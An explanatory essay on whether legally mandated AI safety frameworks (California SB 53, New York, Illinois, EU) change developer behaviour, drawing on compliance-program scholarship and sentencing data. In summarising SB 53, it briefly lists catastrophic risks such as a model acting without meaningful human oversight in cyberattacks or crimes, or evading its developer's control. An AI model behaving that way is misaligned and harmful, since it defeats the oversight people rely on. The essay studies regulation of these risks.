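# Do Mandated AI Safety Frameworks Reduce Risk or Only Produce Paperwork?

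## What the laws require of AI developers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models. In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model shows it. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

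AI safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to write one, publish it and follow it. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has comparable rules. All of these rules require a company to write down and disclose its own safety procedures, rather than meet a safety level set by the government.

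### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own, though nobody could fine them for breaking that promise.

California's first attempt at a law, Senate Bill 1047, went well beyond disclosure and would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom asked instead for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that a working group of experts then wrote a report on what those rules might be. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB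 1047, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, based on the group's advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

Legislators narrowed the bill again before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they confined the framework duty to large developers and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the narrower law had not covered a hacking incident at OpenAI, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake.

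### California's SB 53, step by step

Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

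The risk at issue is narrow and very grave. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of the forms that the act lists:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
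- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count lost share value as damage. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful federal government activity. Under the oversight condition, a gang that closely directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack does not obviously create a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, because people supervise the model throughout.

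A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, so the duty covers the company's conduct as well as the document. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Several follow the conditional logic of the voluntary policies: how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to incidents, and the internal governance meant to ensure that the developer carries out the rest. Finally, it must address the risks of the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk that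 a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. Developers must also publish a transparency report at or before the release of each new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the report that developers already publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains the required information.

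Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

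Developers report some information only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers must also report any of a short list of grave events, called critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

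Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under this clause.

### The company chooses and the law binds

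SB 53 lists the topics a developer's framework must cover and leaves the content to the company. It does not set how dangerous a model may be, which tests a developer must run, or what result should stop a release. What the company writes is then legally binding, because a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable to a penalty.

Two developers with equally capable models can make different promises in their frameworks. One might promise that an outside team will attack the safeguards before every release, and the other that senior staff will weigh all relevant evidence. If both then release a model after an internal meeting and no outside test, only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same risk from both.

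There is presumably some minimum standard, since the Attorney General can also penalise a failure to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with no thresholds would hardly be compliant. That minimum is unsettled. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. They defend the law's basic design, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that a premature rule could entrench a bad policy. On their account, the act is partly a way to gather evidence for later, firmer rules. California may already be moving towards such rules. In a November 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the Governor of California promised next steps on "mandatory safety standards".

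SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework but lets it switch to a weaker one if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The developer has up to 30 days after the change to publish, so for some weeks it could be following a framework that nobody outside the company has seen.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revision as an alignment with California. The amendment added the $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a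 first violation (originally $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (originally $30 million). New York kept a rulemaking power that California's legislators had removed from their own bill. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's financial services department can make rules under the act. Those rules might eventually limit developers' freedom to decide what their frameworks contain, without a new statute.

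Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It follows the same template as the other states' laws and closely tracks their definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify as the first such duty in any state (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

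Unlike the American laws, the EU's AI Act directly obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. It presumes such risk where training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and hold back any model that exceeds it. They send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only summaries. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so much of the framework's content remains their choice. But the Act requires them to mitigate risk whatever their framework says, so a provider that fully follows a weak framework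 can still be in breach.

| Law | In force | Who carries the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
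| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Federal preemption

A federal statute could displace all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way wherever federal law preempts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not repeal state statutes, so the matter passed to the courts and Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated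 a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group was still contesting each federal move. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Developers therefore have to prepare for the January dates.

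### Models below the compute threshold

The three state laws identify dangerous models by the number of operations used to train them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. This is a reason to doubt that counting operations works. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the explanation is fast algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more ability out of each operation.

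SB 53 counts both the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, and any further training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure also includes both stages. By Anthropic's own numbers, most of its 2026 models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold.

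Anthropic is still subject to the law, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and the disclosure concerned only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute than the threshold. But the main duties, which are the framework, transparency reports and incident reports, apply to frontier models specifically. The whistleblower chapter is broader and covers foundation models in general. Anthropic could therefore release a very capable Claude model below the threshold without a transparency report and not violate SB 53. It could choose to apply its framework to every model, but it is unclear whether the Attorney General could then penalise a lapse on a smaller one, since the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

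The counting rule also leaves some cases uncertain. It includes later modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", so a series of releases built on one original model may add up to more than 10^26 even if no single step comes near it. The rule has no express provision for a small model that learns from the outputs of a large one, so it is unclear whether the large model's training counts towards the small model's total.

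California has a slow procedure for revising the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and the legislature then decides. The criteria reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* conflict over using a compute count. A compute count helps developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, as the criteria require. But the criteria also say outsiders should be able to verify the answer, and they have trouble doing so. For example, Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one group of Claude models and has now lowered the estimate.

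Lowering the compute threshold is the obvious fix. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs because it would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the cutoff at about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models. Based on Kaplan's disclosure, the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models. The objection is also weaker against the state laws, because their revenue test already exempts small companies from the framework requirement, whatever the compute threshold.

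### Four things a mandate may achieve

A developer whose model falls under the law may publish a framework and still comply only cosmetically, meaning that it has the documents and offices the law requires but hasn't changed its conduct. To tell whether this has happened, we have to separate four effects that a mandate may have. Testing for hacking ability can illustrate them.

A law that mandates safety frameworks could have effects at four levels. First, the company publishes a framework on its website that promises to test each new model for hacking ability. Second, staff run the test before release, as the framework describes. Third, the result leads the company to delay the release or add a safeguard it would otherwise have left out. Fourth, the risk falls, so that a catastrophic cyberattack becomes less likely than it would have been without the law.

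Any of these can happen without the next. Staff can run a test faithfully when the launch date is already fixed, and a company can delay a launch over a danger that was never real. Risk might even fall without anyone at the company changing their mind, if the published reports lead a government or a customer to take precautions. Ziosi and colleagues hope for roughly this when they describe SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policy.

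A published framework is weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything, because the largest developers were already publishing them before the law. In the act's findings, the legislature called the practice an industry norm and objected only that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. SB 53 also requires a company to implement and comply with its framework, but a skipped test, unlike a missing framework, is usually visible only to staff. The act requires a company to describe how it reviews its assessments before a release, but a review that never changes a release would satisfy that requirement.

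## Why a company might produce paper instead of safety

Legal scholars debated paper compliance long before AI safety frameworks existed. Most of them studied compliance programs, the internal rules, training, monitoring and reporting channels that companies set up to avoid breaking the law. Critics say companies can get the legal benefit of a good program by buying something that only looks like one. Defenders of mandatory safety plans reply that companies should write the plans themselves because nobody else knows enough to do it.

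### Programs that satisfy a court without changing conduct

Many American laws reduce or remove a company's liability for misconduct if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance program. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that this encourages companies to imitate effective programs. A court can see that a company has a code of conduct, a training course, a hotline and a senior officer in charge, but it can't easily tell whether any of these stops people from breaking the law, especially when it judges the program after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from illegal conduct can therefore adopt these visible measures, lower its liability and continue the illegal conduct.

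A company may produce paper instead of safety because breaking the law is profitable, either because penalties are low or because the authorities miss many violations. Its managers may also benefit from violations, since they collect the gains and bear few of the losses. Krawiec thinks even a company that already behaves well has to buy an elaborate compliance program, because courts treat companies without one harshly.

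Krawiec grants that not all programs are shams and that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. But she argued in 2003 that there is too little evidence that programs deter misconduct to justify the legal reward for having them. In another article, *Organizational Misconduct*, she goes further and predicts that any system of liability based on internal programs is likely to fail, because courts and agencies lack information about whether the programs work.

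SB 53 differs somewhat from the laws she had in mind. In her examples, a program is a defence to some other offence, such as fraud or discrimination. SB 53 requires the framework itself and sets no separate fine for causing a catastrophe. But compliance is hard to judge under SB 53 too. The Attorney General can read a framework in an afternoon, whereas finding out whether staff tested a model properly would take internal records and probably a witness.

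Krawiec also points out that no statute settles everything, and that much of the work of deciding what a law requires in practice falls to the regulated companies and their lawyers and consultants, who tend to fill the gaps in their own favour. SB 53 leaves an unusually large gap because developers write most of the content of their own obligations. A developer could make a demanding promise, break it and hope that nobody finds out, but it is safer for the developer to make a promise so loose that it could hardly break it.

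In Krawiec's account, companies mislead the courts. The sociologist Lauren Edelman thought courts could go wrong even if no one misled them. Her theory of legal endogeneity is that the organizations subject to a law help create its meaning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers which offices or procedures to set up. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, people came to see them as normal signs of a fair employer. Lawyers recommended them, and judges, many of whom had led organizations or represented large ones, began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

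*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then looked at who won. It counted deference only where a judge treated a structure as a sign of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In one case, an appeals court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless.

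By 1999, more than 35% of district court opinions involved deference of this kind. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, after controlling for the type of case and the people involved. This drop was nearly as large as the one seen when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

These figures do not prove that deference caused the losses, since a judge might decide for the employer first and cite the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the link, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

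The same thing could happen with AI frameworks. In a comment on Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), Krawiec identified three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. All three hold for frontier AI. California's legislators even adopted a type of document that AI companies invented. However, *When Organizations Rule* found that courts were most likely to defer to organizations when plaintiffs lacked clout, and a state Attorney General has considerable clout. Courts may therefore examine a framework more closely when the state challenges it.

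William Laufer argues in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) that companies buy compliance much as they buy insurance. They spend just enough to persuade prosecutors to blame a crime on a "wayward" employee and not on the company. Once the company has shifted the risk, it has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Senior managers can go on "winking", Laufer's term for setting targets that staff cannot meet honestly while taking care not to learn how staff meet them.

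At an AI developer, winking might start with a launch date that leaves four days for a ten-day test. An engineer cuts the test short and signs the form anyway. If the model later causes harm, the company can say that its framework required the full test and the engineer ignored it. The company could still be fined under SB 53, because the developer is liable for breaking its framework no matter who skipped the test. But this defense might help if the company is accused of violating the act's ban on misleading statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Executives who never heard that the test was cut short can more easily say that they believed their own public report.

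Laufer also claims that cosmetic compliance can increase wrongdoing. This is harder to accept, because his own classification of companies implies that even insincere spending does some good. He rates misconduct as worst where managers tolerate it and spend nothing on compliance, and as only moderate where they tolerate it but spend heavily.

### Why regulators let companies write their own plans

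The critics show that a company can fake a plan, but not that another kind of rule would work better. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), compares three kinds of rule. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works well if companies are alike and their methods are stable. It can prescribe a result, such as a limit on emissions, if someone can measure the result at reasonable cost. Both approaches do badly where companies differ, methods keep changing and nobody can measure the result. The regulator can still require companies to analyse their own risks and plan against them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

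Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat processors identify the points in their own production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Capability thresholds in AI frameworks are similar to these limits. But the department also tests meat samples for salmonella and E. coli, which gives it a rough check on whether the processors' controls work. Regulators have no comparable test of whether an AI framework prevents catastrophes, because those catastrophes have not happened.

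Frontier AI otherwise fits the theory very well. The catastrophes that SB 53 covers are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of how careful a company was, and a test written into law could be obsolete within months. Developers know far more than any agency about what their models can do and how their safeguards fail. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves and consider reasonable, and that companies with room to experiment may find better methods than a regulator would prescribe.

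A planning duty can also help when a company has never looked for a hazard. Searching costs money, and managers may not expect to find anything that justifies the expense. If the law makes them search, they may discover problems that are worth fixing for the company's own sake. In that case the regulator only has to enforce the planning.

A duty to carry out plans can backfire if the law leaves planning voluntary. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. If planning costs less than $100,000, the company will do it without being required to. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the government will force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning then drops to minus $100,000, so the company is better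 off not planning.

Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case a company lacks sufficient reason either to plan or to carry out the plan, so the law has to require both, as SB 53 does. A developer under SB 53 cannot simply refuse to plan, but if its framework requires expensive safeguards whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability, it still has a reason to test less rigorously.

Coglianese and Lazer propose that regulators see enough of the planning, and understand it well enough, to judge it for themselves. They conclude that management-based regulation succeeds only if the government can raise the expected penalty for bad planning or for ignoring the plan, either by catching more violations or by punishing them harder. This position is surprisingly close to Krawiec's, and much of the disagreement is about whether regulators can tell a good plan from an imitation. In *Management-Based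 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged the likely results of such strategies too small or unreliable to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

California's advisers also made an argument about timing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called their approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Scott Singer and colleagues apply it to SB 53 in the guide *Trust but Verify*, where they describe an "evidence dilemma" between rushing into a bad rule and leaving the public exposed. They propose letting companies design their own safeguards for now, requiring them to disclose the supporting evidence, having public bodies check it, and using the lessons to write better rules. On this view, a mandate could be worth having even if it changed no company's conduct this year.

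The argument depends heavily on whether someone checks companies' reports. If developers file cosmetic reports saying that every model passed its tests, lawmakers may be worse off than with no reports, because the reports will give them false confidence. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and reports of harmful incidents alongside companies' own disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

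Unverified disclosure still has some value. Anyone can compare two published frameworks and notice that one omits a threshold. A specific promise gives a worried employee something definite to report if the company breaks it. But neither shows lawmakers whether the safeguards work, which is what they most need to know to write a better rule.

### The company's choice as an inequality

Both sides make claims about the same short calculation. The version here simplifies Coglianese and Lazer's model and describes a company that cares only about money.

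Let C be the extra cost of a real program compared with a paper one, including staff, computing time and any sales lost to delay. Let F be the fine, p_paper the chance that the state fines a company with a paper program, and p_real the chance that it fines a company with a real one. With a paper program, the company expects to lose p_paper × F. With a real program, it expects to lose C + p_real × F. It builds the real program only if

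C < F × (p_paper − p_real)

The part in brackets is the detection gap, or how much more likely a fine is for the company that is faking.

California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million. If a company with a paper program has a 50% chance of being fined that amount and a company with a real program has a 10% chance, a real program lowers the expected fine by $400,000. The company will pay for real testing only if the extra cost is less than that. With perfect enforcement, the figure rises to $1 million, the most it can be for one violation.

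A developer earning $17 billion a quarter takes in about $185 million a day, so the largest possible fine for one violation, $1 million, equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. Delaying a model by a day costs less than a full day's revenue, because existing models continue to sell and many waiting customers will buy the new one a day later. But the delay costs more than the fine if the company loses just over half of one percent of that day's revenue. A two-week delay that loses the company 1% of its revenue over the period costs about $26 million.

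Penalties can accumulate because the maximum applies to each violation. If every skipped test and misleading statement counted separately, 26 violations could cost a company $26 million in California. In New York, where the maximum is higher for repeat violations, ten could cost $28 million. To reach these totals, the state would have to discover and prove every violation and win the maximum each time.

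The fine therefore looks large enough to make a company publish a framework or write up a test that staff ran anyway, since either probably costs much less than $400,000. It looks far too small to make a company hold back a profitable model. A company that responded only to fines would produce the documents but ignore them when deciding whether to release a model, which is the decision they were supposed to inform.

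A bigger fine helps only if there is a detection gap, meaning that a company with a paper program is more likely to be caught than one with a real program. The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for a developer earning $17 billion a quarter. With a detection gap of ten percentage points, a fine that size would justify spending up to $200 million on a real program. But a company can close the gap by promising very little. If its framework says only that senior staff will weigh the relevant evidence, it is hard to catch the company breaking it, so p_paper, the chance of being caught with a paper program, is close to zero.

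A developer with a detailed framework and rigorous tests could even be more likely to be fined than one with a vague framework and weak tests, because it has more promises to break and its tests create records of what it found. Suppose the first developer has a 10% chance of a fine and the second has a 5% chance. The fine is then a reason to choose paperwork over safety, and raising it makes the reason stronger. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, predicts more generally that companies will resist more when violations are hard to detect and the rules are costly to follow. SB 53's requirements for frontier models meet both conditions, at least where following the framework means delaying a release.

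### Losses other than fines

A company that gets caught may also lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its reputation. Let L be the cost of lawsuits and R the cost of lost customers and reputation, and suppose for simplicity that they follow from the same discovery as the fine. A real program may also save the company money by preventing accidents that would have hurt the company itself. Call that saving H. The condition becomes

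C < (F + L + R) × (p_paper − p_real) + H

Suppose exposure would cost the developer 1% of its yearly revenue in lost business, or about $680 million. With a detection gap of ten percentage points, that threat amounts to an expected loss of $68 million, compared with $100,000 for a $1 million fine. That would be enough to justify the two-week delay. So a mandate with small fines could still work, but only if it made faking much easier to detect and customers, investors or courts then reacted strongly.

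R may be smaller than this. Food companies have some incentive to be careful because contaminated food makes their own customers ill, but Coglianese and Lazer find even that incentive too weak, since it is hard to trace an illness to a particular plant. The victims of an AI catastrophe might have no connection to the developer's customers, who could be happy with the product. Investors may not help much either. *Short Changing Compliance* argues that markets and managers are both probably short-sighted about compliance. Companies with the most misconduct to prevent gain most from spending on compliance, so investors could take a large compliance budget as a sign of misconduct, and a manager paid in stock would prefer not to reveal one. Mandatory publication should weaken this motive a little, because a company no longer stands out merely by publishing.

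Lawsuits after a catastrophe could ruin a company, but it cannot pay out more than it is worth. Damage beyond that amount therefore does not enter its calculation, and H has the same limit. A victim could use a broken promise in the framework as evidence of carelessness, but if Edelman is right, a judge might also treat a kept promise as evidence of care, even if the promise was very weak.

If a real safety program saves more through fewer accidents than it costs, a well-informed company would build one without any law. The mandate then makes a difference only where managers had not noticed the savings, which is where a duty to plan works best. AI developers were already studying catastrophic risks before SB 53, so the largest have probably found the obvious savings. Companies that had never written a framework may have more to discover.

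The inequality also treats the company as one person, although managers make the decisions. If a manager's bonus depends on a launch date, a delay could cost the manager the bonus, while shareholders pay the fine and absorb the lost sales. The threat of exposure may then do little to change the manager's mind, even when exposure would badly hurt the company. Some managers would accept the delay anyway because they do not want to release something dangerous, and for them the inequality is too pessimistic. They may not need a mandate to act carefully, but a binding framework could help them win an argument with colleagues who want to launch.

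## Lighter fines for companies with compliance programs

Since November 1991, U.S. federal sentencing guidelines have let courts reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance program at the time of the crime. The guidelines were one of the main targets of Krawiec's criticism, and they have a long statistical record.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984 to write sentencing policy for federal judges, spent several years drafting the guidelines for organizations. According to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history that the Commission published, the Senate was worried about fines small enough for a company to write off as a business cost. The Commission considered basing fines either on a company's blame and ability to pay, or on the harm it did and how likely the authorities were to catch it. The final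 version combines blame with harm. The seriousness of the crime sets a base fine, and the company's blame sets a multiplier, which a good compliance program can lower.

### What makes a program "effective"

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), a company must take care to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and respect for the law. At a minimum, it has to:

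- write standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime;
- have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
- train directors, managers and employees;
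- monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the program, and let staff report problems without fear of retaliation;
- reward people for following the program and discipline those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps against them;
- respond to any crime it finds and change the program if necessary.

The company must also assess which crimes are likely in its business. If its sales staff can set prices, for example, it needs procedures against price-fixing. Small companies can be less formal and train people at ordinary staff meetings.

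A crime does not by itself prove that the program was ineffective. If it did, no company could get the credit, since every company at sentencing has committed a crime. But if similar misconduct happens again, the court has reason to doubt that the company took reasonable steps.

Of all these requirements, the hardest to verify is probably the one about culture, which the Commission added in 2004.

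### What the discount is worth

The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offenses by seriousness, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Every company starts with a culpability score of 5, which carries a minimum multiplier of 1 and a maximum of 2. If the base fine is $10 million and there are no adjustments, the court chooses a fine between $10 million and $20 million.

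An effective compliance program lowers the score by 3 points, to 2. The multipliers are then 0.4 and 0.8, so the fine range falls by 60% at both ends, to $4 million to $8 million. This saves the company $6 million to $12 million.

Other adjustments can matter more:

| Company with a $10 million base fine | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $10–20 million |
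| Effective program | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $4–8 million |
| No program, but full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | 0.60–1.20 | $6–12 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No program, but prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No program, at least 5,000 employees, and a senior executive involved | 10 | 2.00–4.00 | $20–40 million |

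A company that reports its own crime before it faces the threat of an investigation can get the lowest fine range without a compliance program. The multipliers stop falling at a score of zero, so a program would not lower the range further, though the judge could consider it when choosing a fine within the range. A program might still have helped the company find the crime early enough to report it.

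The court adds to the fine any gain from the crime that the company has not paid back in some other way, so the discount does not let the company keep the proceeds.

A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense after learning of it. It normally also loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Willful ignorance means not investigating despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, which covers much of what Laufer calls winking. If the person involved was a manager below the top level, or the company has fewer than 200 employees, the court presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can argue otherwise.

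Since 2010, companies of any size have been able to keep the credit even if a senior executive was involved in the crime, provided they meet four conditions. The people running the program must report directly to the board, and none of them may have been involved in the crime or willfully ignorant of it. The program must have found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

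Before any crime has happened, the discount is worth much less than $6 million. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of a conviction with a $10 million base fine, the expected saving is $300,000 to $600,000, provided the court accepts that the program was effective. A company with thousands of employees could easily spend more than that on a serious program. The discount alone may therefore not justify a program, but prosecutors can also decide not to bring charges because a company has one.

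### Thirty years of sentencing figures

Courts have almost never given the discount. From fiscal year 1992 to 2021, federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations, and Grilli and colleagues count only 11 that received credit for an effective program. Many of the others were never eligible, because the fine rules exclude environmental crimes and several other kinds of offense, and courts can skip the rules when a company can't pay. Of the 2,421 organizations to which courts did apply the rules, about one in 220 got the credit.

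Of the organizations for which the Commission reports this information, 89.6% had no compliance program and 398 had one. Only 11 of those 398 got credit for their programs, though the fine rules will not have applied to all of them.

Six of the 11 companies had fewer than 50 employees. None had reported its own crime, and seven had points added because people in authority took part in the offense or tolerated it. The court records do not describe the programs in enough detail for the Commission to explain what made them effective.

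The pattern continued in fiscal year 2025. Courts sentenced 110 organizations that year and are known to have applied the fine rules to 36, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. Two-thirds of the 36 had points added because people in authority took part in the offense or tolerated it. None got credit for self-reporting, and one got credit for its compliance program. The table lists the other 35 as having "no compliance and ethics program", but this probably means only that they received no credit. In fiscal year 2021, 58% of sentenced organizations reported having some kind of program.

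These figures weaken one part of the argument that companies profit from cosmetic programs. Krawiec feared that courts would reward such programs, but in federal sentencing hardly any company has received credit for a compliance program of any kind. The judges in Edelman's employment cases were much more generous, perhaps because they were still deciding whether the employer had done anything wrong. A company at sentencing has already been convicted, and the guidelines give the court specific reasons to refuse the credit.

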